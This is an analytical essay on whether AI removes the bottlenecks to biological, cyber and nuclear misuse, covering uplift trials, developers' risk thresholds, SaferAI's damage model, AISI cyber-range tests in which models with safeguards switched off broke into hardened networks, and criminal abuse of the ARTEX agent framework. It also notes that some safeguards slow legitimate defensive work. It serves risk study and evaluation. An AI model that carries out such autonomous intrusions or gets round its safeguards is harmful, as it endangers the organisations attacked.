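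The main test was a sequence of three tasks that stood in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. Four of the novices with AI (5.2 percent) and five of those without it (6.6 percent) completed the sequence. The researchers had planned for 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 27 and 12 percent. All of them overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected AI to more than double the number.

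Nine successes were too few to show much about the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in the study, including one before and one after the core sequence, in a statistical model they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 86 percent probability that AI helps at all.

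In the same model, AI makes people an estimated 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Raising 1.4 to the third power would overstate this improvement as a near tripling. One likely reason for the difference is that people with AI did slightly worse at completing one of the three tasks, DNA assembly.

The AI group got further on average. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead appears again at each later step. But it suggests that AI helped people get started, and some of them might have finished with more time.

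The results for single tasks do not clearly support either side of the dispute. The organisers expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55 percent of the group without AI succeeded, far more than expected. In the group with AI, 69 percent succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without it. That difference was statistically significant, but the comparison leaves out participants who dropped out and so loses some of the protection of random assignment.

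So most novices with an internet connection could do a task that supposedly depended on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and they didn't learn the task mainly from text. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge may be learnable by watching a demonstration.

Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often failed at the part that people can put into words, suggesting the wrong materials or producing incorrect sequences. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, who led the study with Luca Righetti, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

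SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding novices back. This matters for forecasting because the next version of a chatbot may correct the bad advice, but greater accuracy won't help people much if they fail because they lack hands-on practice.

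The gap between the two experiments therefore has at least three possible explanations. AI may have improved the written plan while the novices still lacked the skill to carry it out. Its instructions may have satisfied a grader but contained errors that mattered in the lab. Or the novices without AI may have found good enough instructions online, so AI only replaced a resource they already had. Hong and colleagues' participants had to work out their own methods, so planning was part of their task. Better planning alone evidently didn't raise completion by a large amount, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate rise.

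Novices also get less out of a model than they could. On SecureBio's virology test, Hindustan Times reports, novices with AI scored 28 percent, about half of what the latest models scored working alone (55 to 61 percent). The gap is more likely due to novices not knowing what to ask, or changing correct answers to wrong ones, than to refusals. Almost 90 percent of the participants in Zhang's study said they had little difficulty getting relevant information despite the safeguards.

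Practice or a better interface might recover some of that loss. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and many never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies, by contrast, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows whether heavier use causes success, since people who work harder may also ask more questions.

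The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are now more than a year old. The institute had already reported in 2025 that the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than human experts on its troubleshooting questions, and that models had begun to interpret laboratory photographs better than experts. Those tests measure the quality of a model's advice, and repeating the trial with current models would show whether better advice now helps more novices finish. Until someone does that, the trial's 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices can do today.

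The trial also covered only part of one stage. The organisers provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial didn't test acquisition or release, or how a group would stay together while hiding from the police.

### Trained people and states

A trained biologist already has much of what those novices lacked. A stage outside her field is more likely to limit her, because few people are skilled at every stage.

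The same AI help can raise a specialist's chance of success far more than a novice's in absolute terms. In an invented example, a specialist has a 70 percent chance of passing each of four stages and a 5 percent chance of passing the fifth, while a novice has a 5 percent chance at all five. If AI raises the chance at the fifth stage to 20 percent for both, each becomes four times as likely to succeed overall. The specialist goes from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, and the novice from about one in 3.2 million to one in 800,000. An uplift trial that reported only the ratio would give the same result for both, although almost all the added danger comes from the specialist, as Sandberg and Nelson's model would suggest.

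There is little evidence about trained people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports results from what it calls Anthropic's expert uplift trials, which compare scores on protocols written with and without AI. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, raised scores by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, by 1.97. Anthropic had decided in advance that a factor of 2 would cause concern. It later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and more prone to critical errors. The samples were small and the figures lacked confidence intervals, so the differences between the models may be due to chance.

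Evaluators of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026, judged no single plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. An earlier RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats Anthropic's trials as the nearest thing to a measurement of the whole chain. That seems generous, because those trials graded written protocols rather than physical work. At least one large trial has tested novices on physical work. No similar trial has tested trained people, so nobody knows whether the gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out is smaller for them, though it probably is.

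Specialists may also benefit from biological design tools, which learn from data on genes and proteins. These tools can propose things that don't exist in nature, whereas language models mainly make existing knowledge easier to use. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such tools to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that attack bacteria. The researchers had the laboratory and the training to build and test the designs. A novice would have gained little from the same software, so these tools are more likely to raise the maximum harm that capable groups could do than to increase the number of such groups.

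A state can hire specialists for every stage and build the facilities, but it can't easily buy an organisation that learns well in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that both the American and Soviet programmes ran into contamination they sometimes couldn't overcome, and lost agents at intermediate stages. She also describes how the prospect of an inspection or a police raid could lead a programme to stop work, move equipment and perhaps destroy documents and stocks. This happened in Iraq and the Soviet Union and at Aum Shinrikyo. If uninterrupted work is the limiting factor for such programmes, outsiders can reduce the danger without finding the weapon, and an AI model that answers technical questions better does little to change that.

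AI might still speed up the parts of a state programme that depend on skilled computer work. The UK AI Security Institute thinks AI could cut one DNA design job from weeks to days, though the models it tested struggled to complete the job without help. Faster design would help a state that was short of designers more than one whose scientists were waiting for results from a test site.

These differences make it hard to name a single bottleneck for biological weapons as a whole. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, told Hindustan Times that we don't know which actor will try to exploit AI's biological abilities first. Critics of the field complain that analysts study only lone novices. Analysts who do this will learn mainly about the people furthest from succeeding.

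### Physical barriers are weakening

The need for materials, equipment and laboratories has so far been reassuring, because a chatbot can't supply them. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says these bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening."

AI systems are automating some of the laboratory work that skilled researchers and experienced colleagues used to do. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites other examples from legitimate research. One AI system plans gene-editing experiments for non-experts, another designed 92 antibody-like molecules that researchers then tested, and a third uses smart glasses and robots to guide people through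 laboratory work. None of these systems has produced a weapon or anything like one.

Olvera accepts that automated laboratories could eventually remove the need for people to learn much of the tacit knowledge they now require. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected this. For now, though, companies build these systems for particular purposes and specialists have to recalibrate them for each new job, so a novice couldn't simply rent one and use it for something else. She also expects legitimate laboratories to refuse the most dangerous work, although she notes that the rules for automated ones are not yet in place.

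If automation does spread, the bottleneck will move from skill to access. Instead of years of training, a person would need permission to use someone else's machines. That could make the danger easier to control, because a company can refuse access to its machines but can't take away a skill someone has already learned. It could also increase the danger if nobody checks customers, because getting permission would then take much less time than training. This is one reason governments care about checking orders for synthetic DNA, and the United States has introduced new rules for these checks.

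A weakened barrier may still stop almost everyone who faces it. But general-purpose automation could well affect several stages at once, and small gains at each would compound.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that acquisition and release may each have more than one route, so a single number for either stage can make success look less likely than it is. The paper concludes that the physical barriers are real at present but that developers should keep checking whether they still hold. That is sensible, though its examples show only that automation is advancing, not how far any barrier has fallen for someone who means harm.

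### What developers' thresholds assume

A developer that defines the point at which it will apply stronger safeguards has to say who would be getting help and with what. The wording therefore implies a view of the bottleneck, whether or not the developer intended it to. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the wording that three companies were using by mid-2026.

| Developer | Who gets help at the lower threshold | Result | Obstacle the wording implies |
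|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors | They can create known biological or chemical threats | Knowledge and skill |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | They can create or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Knowledge and skill, up to and including release |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | None in particular |

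OpenAI's wording fits the view that novices fail because they lack knowledge, and that a threat exists once they have made a biological agent. Anthropic's wording also covers release, so a model that helped only with laboratory work might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources and doesn't specify which obstacle AI would help them overcome. Its threshold would cover any help that led to enough harm, but someone has to estimate that harm.

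The upper thresholds assume a more capable actor. Anthropic's threshold covers teams with expert support and weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. OpenAI's applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the technical work without human intervention. The companies evidently think these actors are limited by the difficulty of inventing something new or finding enough skilled labour. None of the three companies sets a threshold specifically for state programmes.

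A company can announce that a model has reached a threshold without having found that the model removes anyone's bottleneck. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower threshold, provisionally and as a precaution. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 while saying it had no definitive evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) likewise report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers introduced stronger safeguards as a precaution. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI asked whether they could rule out the danger, which is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it means their announcements reflect the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models.

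In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold in its policy. It added that, under a literal reading of the upper threshold, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold, because the literal reading didn't match the danger the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

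Anthropic was in effect distinguishing help in general from help at the bottleneck. A threshold worded as "significantly help" doesn't separate the two, so the company has to decide case by case, and outsiders can't check its decisions against the published wording.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a rule that accounts for bottlenecks. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, with uncertainty ranges. The shared lower threshold would apply if the combined improvement passed a preset level, such as a doubling, and came mainly from acquisition, production and release. The paper excludes gains in planning because current models already do so well on tests of that stage.

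This would prevent another high score on a written test from triggering safeguards by itself. But it may go too far in ignoring planning. The models score near the top of some planning tests, but the virology scores suggest that novices who use them don't get the full benefit. A new model that explained itself better, or asked the right questions, could raise novices' chance of making a workable plan without scoring higher itself.

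The proposal also can't be used yet, because nobody has the estimates it needs and there are too few past attacks to check such estimates against. None of the tests that the paper considers as possible indicators is specifically designed to measure release.

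## Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, analysts can get closer to the estimates that are missing for biological weapons. Most steps take place on computers, and a practice network resembles a real target more closely than a written protocol resembles laboratory work. Attacks also happen every day, so analysts can check their forecasts within a year or two.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI argue for putting numbers on AI risk partly because numerical forecasts can be checked. If their model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't change, they know that something is wrong with it. A forecast of "significantly" more damage would be consistent with almost any outcome. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks, acknowledges that attackers seldom publicise their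 failures, victims often keep quiet, and ransom payments fluctuate wildly from year to year. With such poor data, only large errors will be detectable, and a forecast that damage would rise by a fifth might never be confirmed or refuted.

### From a test score to a damage estimate

The SaferAI study, published in December 2025, has six steps:

1. **Scenarios.** The researchers choose nine combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
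2. **Parameters.** They break each scenario into the four quantities in the formula below. They split one of these, the chance of success, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics".
3. **Baseline.** They estimate every parameter for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, mostly from records that predate attackers' widespread use of it.
4. **Indicators.** They pick test scores that might show how much an AI model could help. One test, Cybench, has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions. The other, BountyBench, has 40 real software flaws.
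5. **Mapping.** Experts estimate what each parameter would become if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. **Simulation.** A computer combines the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the expected damage.

For each scenario, the calculation is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The mapping matters most, because no data link benchmark scores to success in real attacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert assumed attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve a particular exercise and any easier one, then estimated, for example, how likely an attacker would be to get into the network. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their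 differences in a workshop, then estimated again.

For one scenario, each expert gave 50 of these estimates per round, one for each of ten parameters at each of five exercises of increasing difficulty. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already passed at least 85 percent of the time.

The human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary specialists, and one human expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

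Each run of the simulation picks one expert, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It doesn't mix experts within a run, because an expert who expects AI to help a lot at one step may expect the same at the others.

### Seven scenarios out of nine

The study compares the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI model that reliably solves everything in both tests. The table shows how the 2025 AI changed the estimated risk. The attacker levels come from the RAND scale, where 1 is a hobbyist and 5 is a leading state.

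| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated risk compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small firm | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firm | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
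| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The attacker's level doesn't predict the size of the rise. The estimates are significantly higher again with the hypothetical AI model, and the simulated specialists often mentioned a narrow bottleneck when explaining them. For sabotage of a large infrastructure site, for instance, they thought the AI of 2025 gave no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI model able to solve every exercise probably would.

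To find out which of the four parameters was responsible for a rise, the researchers divide the credit between them. Because the parameters multiply, they use logarithms:

share of a parameter = log(its own gain) / sum of the sizes of all the logs

As an invented example, suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the attempts per attacker by 1.2 and the chance of success by 2, and doesn't affect the damage per success. Expected damage rises 3.6-fold. On a log scale, the chance of success accounts for 54 percent of the increase, the number of attackers for 32 percent and the attempts per attacker for 14 percent.

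By this measure, no single parameter contributed the most in all nine scenarios. A parameter that explained most of the change in risk in one scenario could contribute little in another, or even lower the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated specialists reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to make them, which amounts to assuming a thermostatic effect.

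The chance of success can be divided in the same way. According to the study's summary, AI helps most with three of the 14 tactics: initial access (getting into the network), execution (running the attacker's code there) and impact (doing the damage). The detailed results add two more, moving between computers and gaining wider access rights. The pattern varies a great deal between scenarios.

The ranking also reflects how the researchers built the models. They sometimes gave reconnaissance, preparation and evasion a 100 percent chance of success and counted the quality of that work in other steps. AI can't improve on 100 percent, so any help it gives with reconnaissance appears in another step, perhaps as better initial access. Because a step can take months and still almost never fail, this is probably one reason why the results differ so much from Google DeepMind's survey, in which preparing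 the means of attack and researching the target used the most resources.

### How much of this is judgement?

The two scenarios in which risk fell are the oddest result. One explanation, which the simulated specialists gave, is that the AI tools of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is statistical. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the simulation works with the mean of a range:

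mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

In an invented example, the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range from 4 to 196, so the mean is 40. An estimator who thinks AI makes things slightly worse gives a best guess of 12 but a much narrower range, from 8 to 16, so the mean is 12. The mean has fallen by 70 percent even though the best guess has risen by 20 percent.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers, and the same tendency may have made some of the rises smaller.

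The AI model alone estimated eight of the nine scenarios, and the one that people also estimated gives another reason to treat its results with caution. In that scenario, the two sets of answers on the chance of passing a step differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the AI model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The total uplift that people expected could be more than ten times as large as the AI model's estimate.

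The experts weren't necessarily right either. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer for every exercise, regardless of difficulty.

Phishing had the largest estimated rise, but neither test measures the ability to deceive people. The AI model must therefore have based its estimate mainly on a general impression of what AI can do, which may be correct but has little to do with the test scores.

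The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also left out new defences because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The study is therefore most useful as a list of premises that specialists can dispute one at a time.

### Early maps and later events

In 2024, Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI described some adversaries as "at least mildly better" because of AI, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024), but federal security officials thought that AI still gave defenders a clear advantage. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of Google DeepMind's simulated attacks. Combining the steps of an attack was still the bottleneck for a model working alone.

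That same month, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, succeeding in only a few cases. Claude did most of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. This division of labour fits the view of the Golden Gate Institute for AI's panelist that states lack knowledge of their targets more than technical skill. It fits less well with SaferAI's estimate that AI reduced the risk from state espionage, but that estimate concerns the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and this campaign may not have been such an operation.

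The clearest evidence that models can now combine the steps comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Human experts would need about 20 hours to do this, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The other ranges in the table are Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, which is newer and harder.

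| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

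The rise from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview is weak evidence of progress, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large by chance more than a third of the time. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had done so before.

Results on isolated tasks are similar. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The new models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which would take an expert 12 hours, so the set can no longer measure the limit of their abilities.

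The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks without active defenders, and the model starts inside, so they don't test whether a model could get in or go unnoticed. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that two models had solved it.

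The models received one objective and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 a run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took nearly 43 hours and cost $429.

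AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms, and one security feature was turned off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual today. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that it may have been more secure than many real networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

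The difficulty of joining steps together stopped a leading model in November 2025 but did not stop another one 13 months later, at least on an unwatched network. An analyst who had treated this bottleneck as a lasting barrier would have been wrong.

### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI had already drawn a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

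Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

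Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, was more reserved. It concluded that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, and that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But according to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies' thresholds refer to well-protected targets, although there is little agreement on what counts as well protected. OpenAI's published examples also cover only two kinds of software, while its first condition refers to "many" systems. AISI's later test is closer to the second condition, because the models had only a goal.

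Almost every company in the Forum treats an AI's ability to find unknown software flaws as a major threshold. They assume that a shortage of such flaws holds attackers back. That was reasonable when finding one took experts weeks, but the assumption becomes less useful as finding them gets easier.

### Real attacks in 2026

An FBI alert of November 2026 gives some indication of whether criminals benefit from AI, which tests on cyber ranges can't show. It concerns ARTEX, a program that directs several AI agents and was meant for authorised security testing. Attackers had used it since at least August, and some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once (throughput uplift)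 and lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks (capability uplift).

Attempts far outnumbered successes. One campaign tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts through a compromised supplier. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* makes clear that this figure refers to attempts, though some accounts reported it as the number of victims. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organisations, about 7 percent of those targeted, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. A Chinese espionage group used the program against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, though press accounts differ on these figures.

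These campaigns seem at odds with SaferAI's finding that attempts per attacker were never the main source of uplift. If a small group can run several campaigns at once, the number of attempts may matter more than the simulated specialists expected. But SaferAI modelled the AI of October 2025, and nobody knows how many of the organisations in the FBI's cases the same people would have attacked without AI.

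In the installations that the FBI analysed, attackers mostly used cheap models rather than the strongest ones. A developer that tests only whether its newest model crosses a threshold could miss a rise in attacks caused by cheap models and better software for directing them.

### What limits attackers when break-ins are cheap?

AISI's result, at $168 a run, suggests that the technical work could cost almost nothing for some targets. If a model succeeded against real networks only once in 20 attempts at the same price, each success would cost about $3,400 in AI fees. An attacker would then care less about how often break-ins succeed and more about the rest of the operation.

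**Access to a capable model** is one remaining limit. OpenAI has restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and plans to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This limit probably won't last. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the leading models, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

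**Targets** limit some attackers more than others. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's forecast assumed that criminals run out of easily compromised machines. AI increases the supply, because which machines are easy to compromise depends on the attacker's skill. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as suppliers' portals and old services. AI does much less to increase the number of victims who hold something valuable or can afford a ransom. A criminal group may therefore be able to break into far more networks than it can profit from.

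SaferAI used paired scenarios, modelling large and small victims separately, to see whether AI would let attackers move up to better-defended targets. The results don't settle the question. SaferAI found little sign of such a shift for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small firms rose but the number attacking large firms barely changed. For infrastructure, AI drew more attackers towards large sites, but successful attacks still rose more at small ones.

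**Turning access into money** may be what limits criminals most, and there is less evidence about it than about any other limit. In SaferAI's scenario about stolen logins, most of the harm comes after the theft, when somebody buys a login and uses it. SaferAI modelled the theft in detail but estimated that last stage only roughly. The known ARTEX cases are just as uninformative about this stage. One gang in South Korea took about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, but the number of records doesn't indicate what anybody paid for them. If many gangs steal the same kind of data, its price should fall.

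A representative of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, told BCS, a professional body for computing, that many attackers respond to the same incentives as legitimate organisations: speed, efficiency and cost. A criminal business that can't collect more ransoms has little reason to pay for more break-ins, even cheap ones. However, Amazon's decoy systems recorded campaigns that looked for credentials to commercial AI models and used the stolen ones to cover the cost of further searches, so the thieves could meet that one expense without first turning anything into money.

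None of this restrains a state that wants secrets or a group that wants to destroy something, because neither needs to be paid.

**Avoiding arrest** still matters for some attackers. South Korean police arrested seven people over the attacks on those 90 organisations, which they had carried out mostly with ARTEX, so AI evidently hadn't made them impossible to find. AI could either strengthen or weaken deterrence. If seven people can attack 90 organisations, arresting them prevents more attacks than it used to, but they also do more damage before the police reach them. Arrest is a weaker threat to attackers whose own government protects them.

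AI models have improved less at evading detection than at other technical skills. In Irregular's tests, Astra averaged 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent on evasion, where Sol scored 51. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at evasion, but on different exercises. Evasion could become the limiting step for attacks on organisations with good security teams.

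Attackers who are fast enough have less need to evade detection. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, but an intrusion that takes three hours may be over before anyone coordinates a response. An analyst who tested only evasion would miss this advantage of speed.

Repairing a flaw before attackers use it makes a break-in harder for every kind of attacker. Defenders therefore have more reason to study the speed of repair than any other limit.

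### Does AI help defenders as much?

AI helps defenders find security problems. Over two weeks, AISI staff used leading models to search a test version of its research platform and found and fixed several real issues. An NCSC official says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that the British government is finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code.

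These results mainly concern finding flaws, which helps attackers too. AISI's exercise included repairs, but on a system its own engineers controlled and understood. A software company that fixes a flaw still depends on thousands of customers to install the fix, and some of them have no security staff. None of these examples measures how much AI shortens the wait for customers to install fixes, so they don't show that AI speeds up defenders as much as attackers.

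Equal speed-ups wouldn't be necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 10 days to exploit a flaw after it becomes public, and a company needs 30 days to install the fix. The company is then exposed for 20 days.

| | Attackers ready after | Company repairs after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 days | 30 days | 20 |
| AI helps only attackers | 1 day | 30 days | 29 |
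| AI helps both | 1 day | 15 days | 14 |

In the last row, attackers are ten times faster and the company only twice as fast, yet the company is safer than before. Once attackers need only a day, further speedups can add at most one more day of exposure, so the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly the company repairs its systems. Haigh's advice to fix flaws within hours instead of days follows the same reasoning.

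The calculation doesn't work for a flaw that attackers discover first, because the company can't repair one it doesn't know about. Defenders therefore need to search their own systems before attackers do, but restrictions on the strongest models affect defenders too. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Restricting access gives defenders with access a head start, but an organisation without it benefits only if someone with access finds the flaw and the organisation then installs the fix.

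Some systems can't be repaired, because their makers no longer support them or because interrupting them would be unsafe. Finding more vulnerabilities in these systems only adds to the list of known problems. The NCSC advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that somebody may already have broken in.

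## Nuclear weapons, influence operations and seizures of power

An attacker with a computer and a capable enough model may already be able to break into some company networks. The same model would hardly help him get a nuclear weapon, because skill is not the main thing he lacks. Technical knowledge is also not enough for an influence operation, which needs an audience, or for a seizure of power, which needs people who will obey.

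### Nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. To build one, a criminal gang or terrorist group would need nuclear material, specialised facilities and, in practice, a government willing to shelter the work. AI supplies none of these, and CSIS considers nuclear proliferation by far the hardest of the fields it reviews, both physically and institutionally.

Some states already have most of what the gang lacks. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced states that understand the whole civilian fuel cycle but have not built weapons. Such a state might still be short of weapons specialists, and Allison and Herzog argue that AI could replace some of their expertise. This could happen without any AI company intending it, because developers improve their models at mathematics, coding and science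 for paying customers, and some of that improvement carries over to weapons work.

This argument is a reason to worry more about states with advanced civilian programmes, but it has little bearing on how much to worry about terrorists or lone amateurs.

Expertise may not be the bottleneck for these states either. Most of them don't appear to want a bomb, and one that did would have to avoid discovery. International inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites, and other governments watch by satellite. A state that gets caught risks sanctions or, as happened to Iran in 2025, airstrikes. Allison and Herzog therefore focus on secrecy, and describe a race between technologies that help a secret programme and those that help detect one. Companies improve the first kind continuously for commercial reasons, while governments tend to improve detection in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery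 of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

They turn this race into a simple model:

expected undetected programmes = ∫ λ(t) × (1 − d(t)) dt

Here λ(*t*) is the number of secret programmes that states start per year, and *d*(*t*) is the chance of detecting one. That chance depends on the gap between a score for detection, which starts at 50, and a score for the technologies that help a secret programme, which starts at 20. Allison and Herzog set λ at 0.05 by giving each of the ten states a 0.5 percent chance of starting a programme in any year. In a second version, λ can rise up to fourfold if detection falls far behind, because more states might then take the risk.

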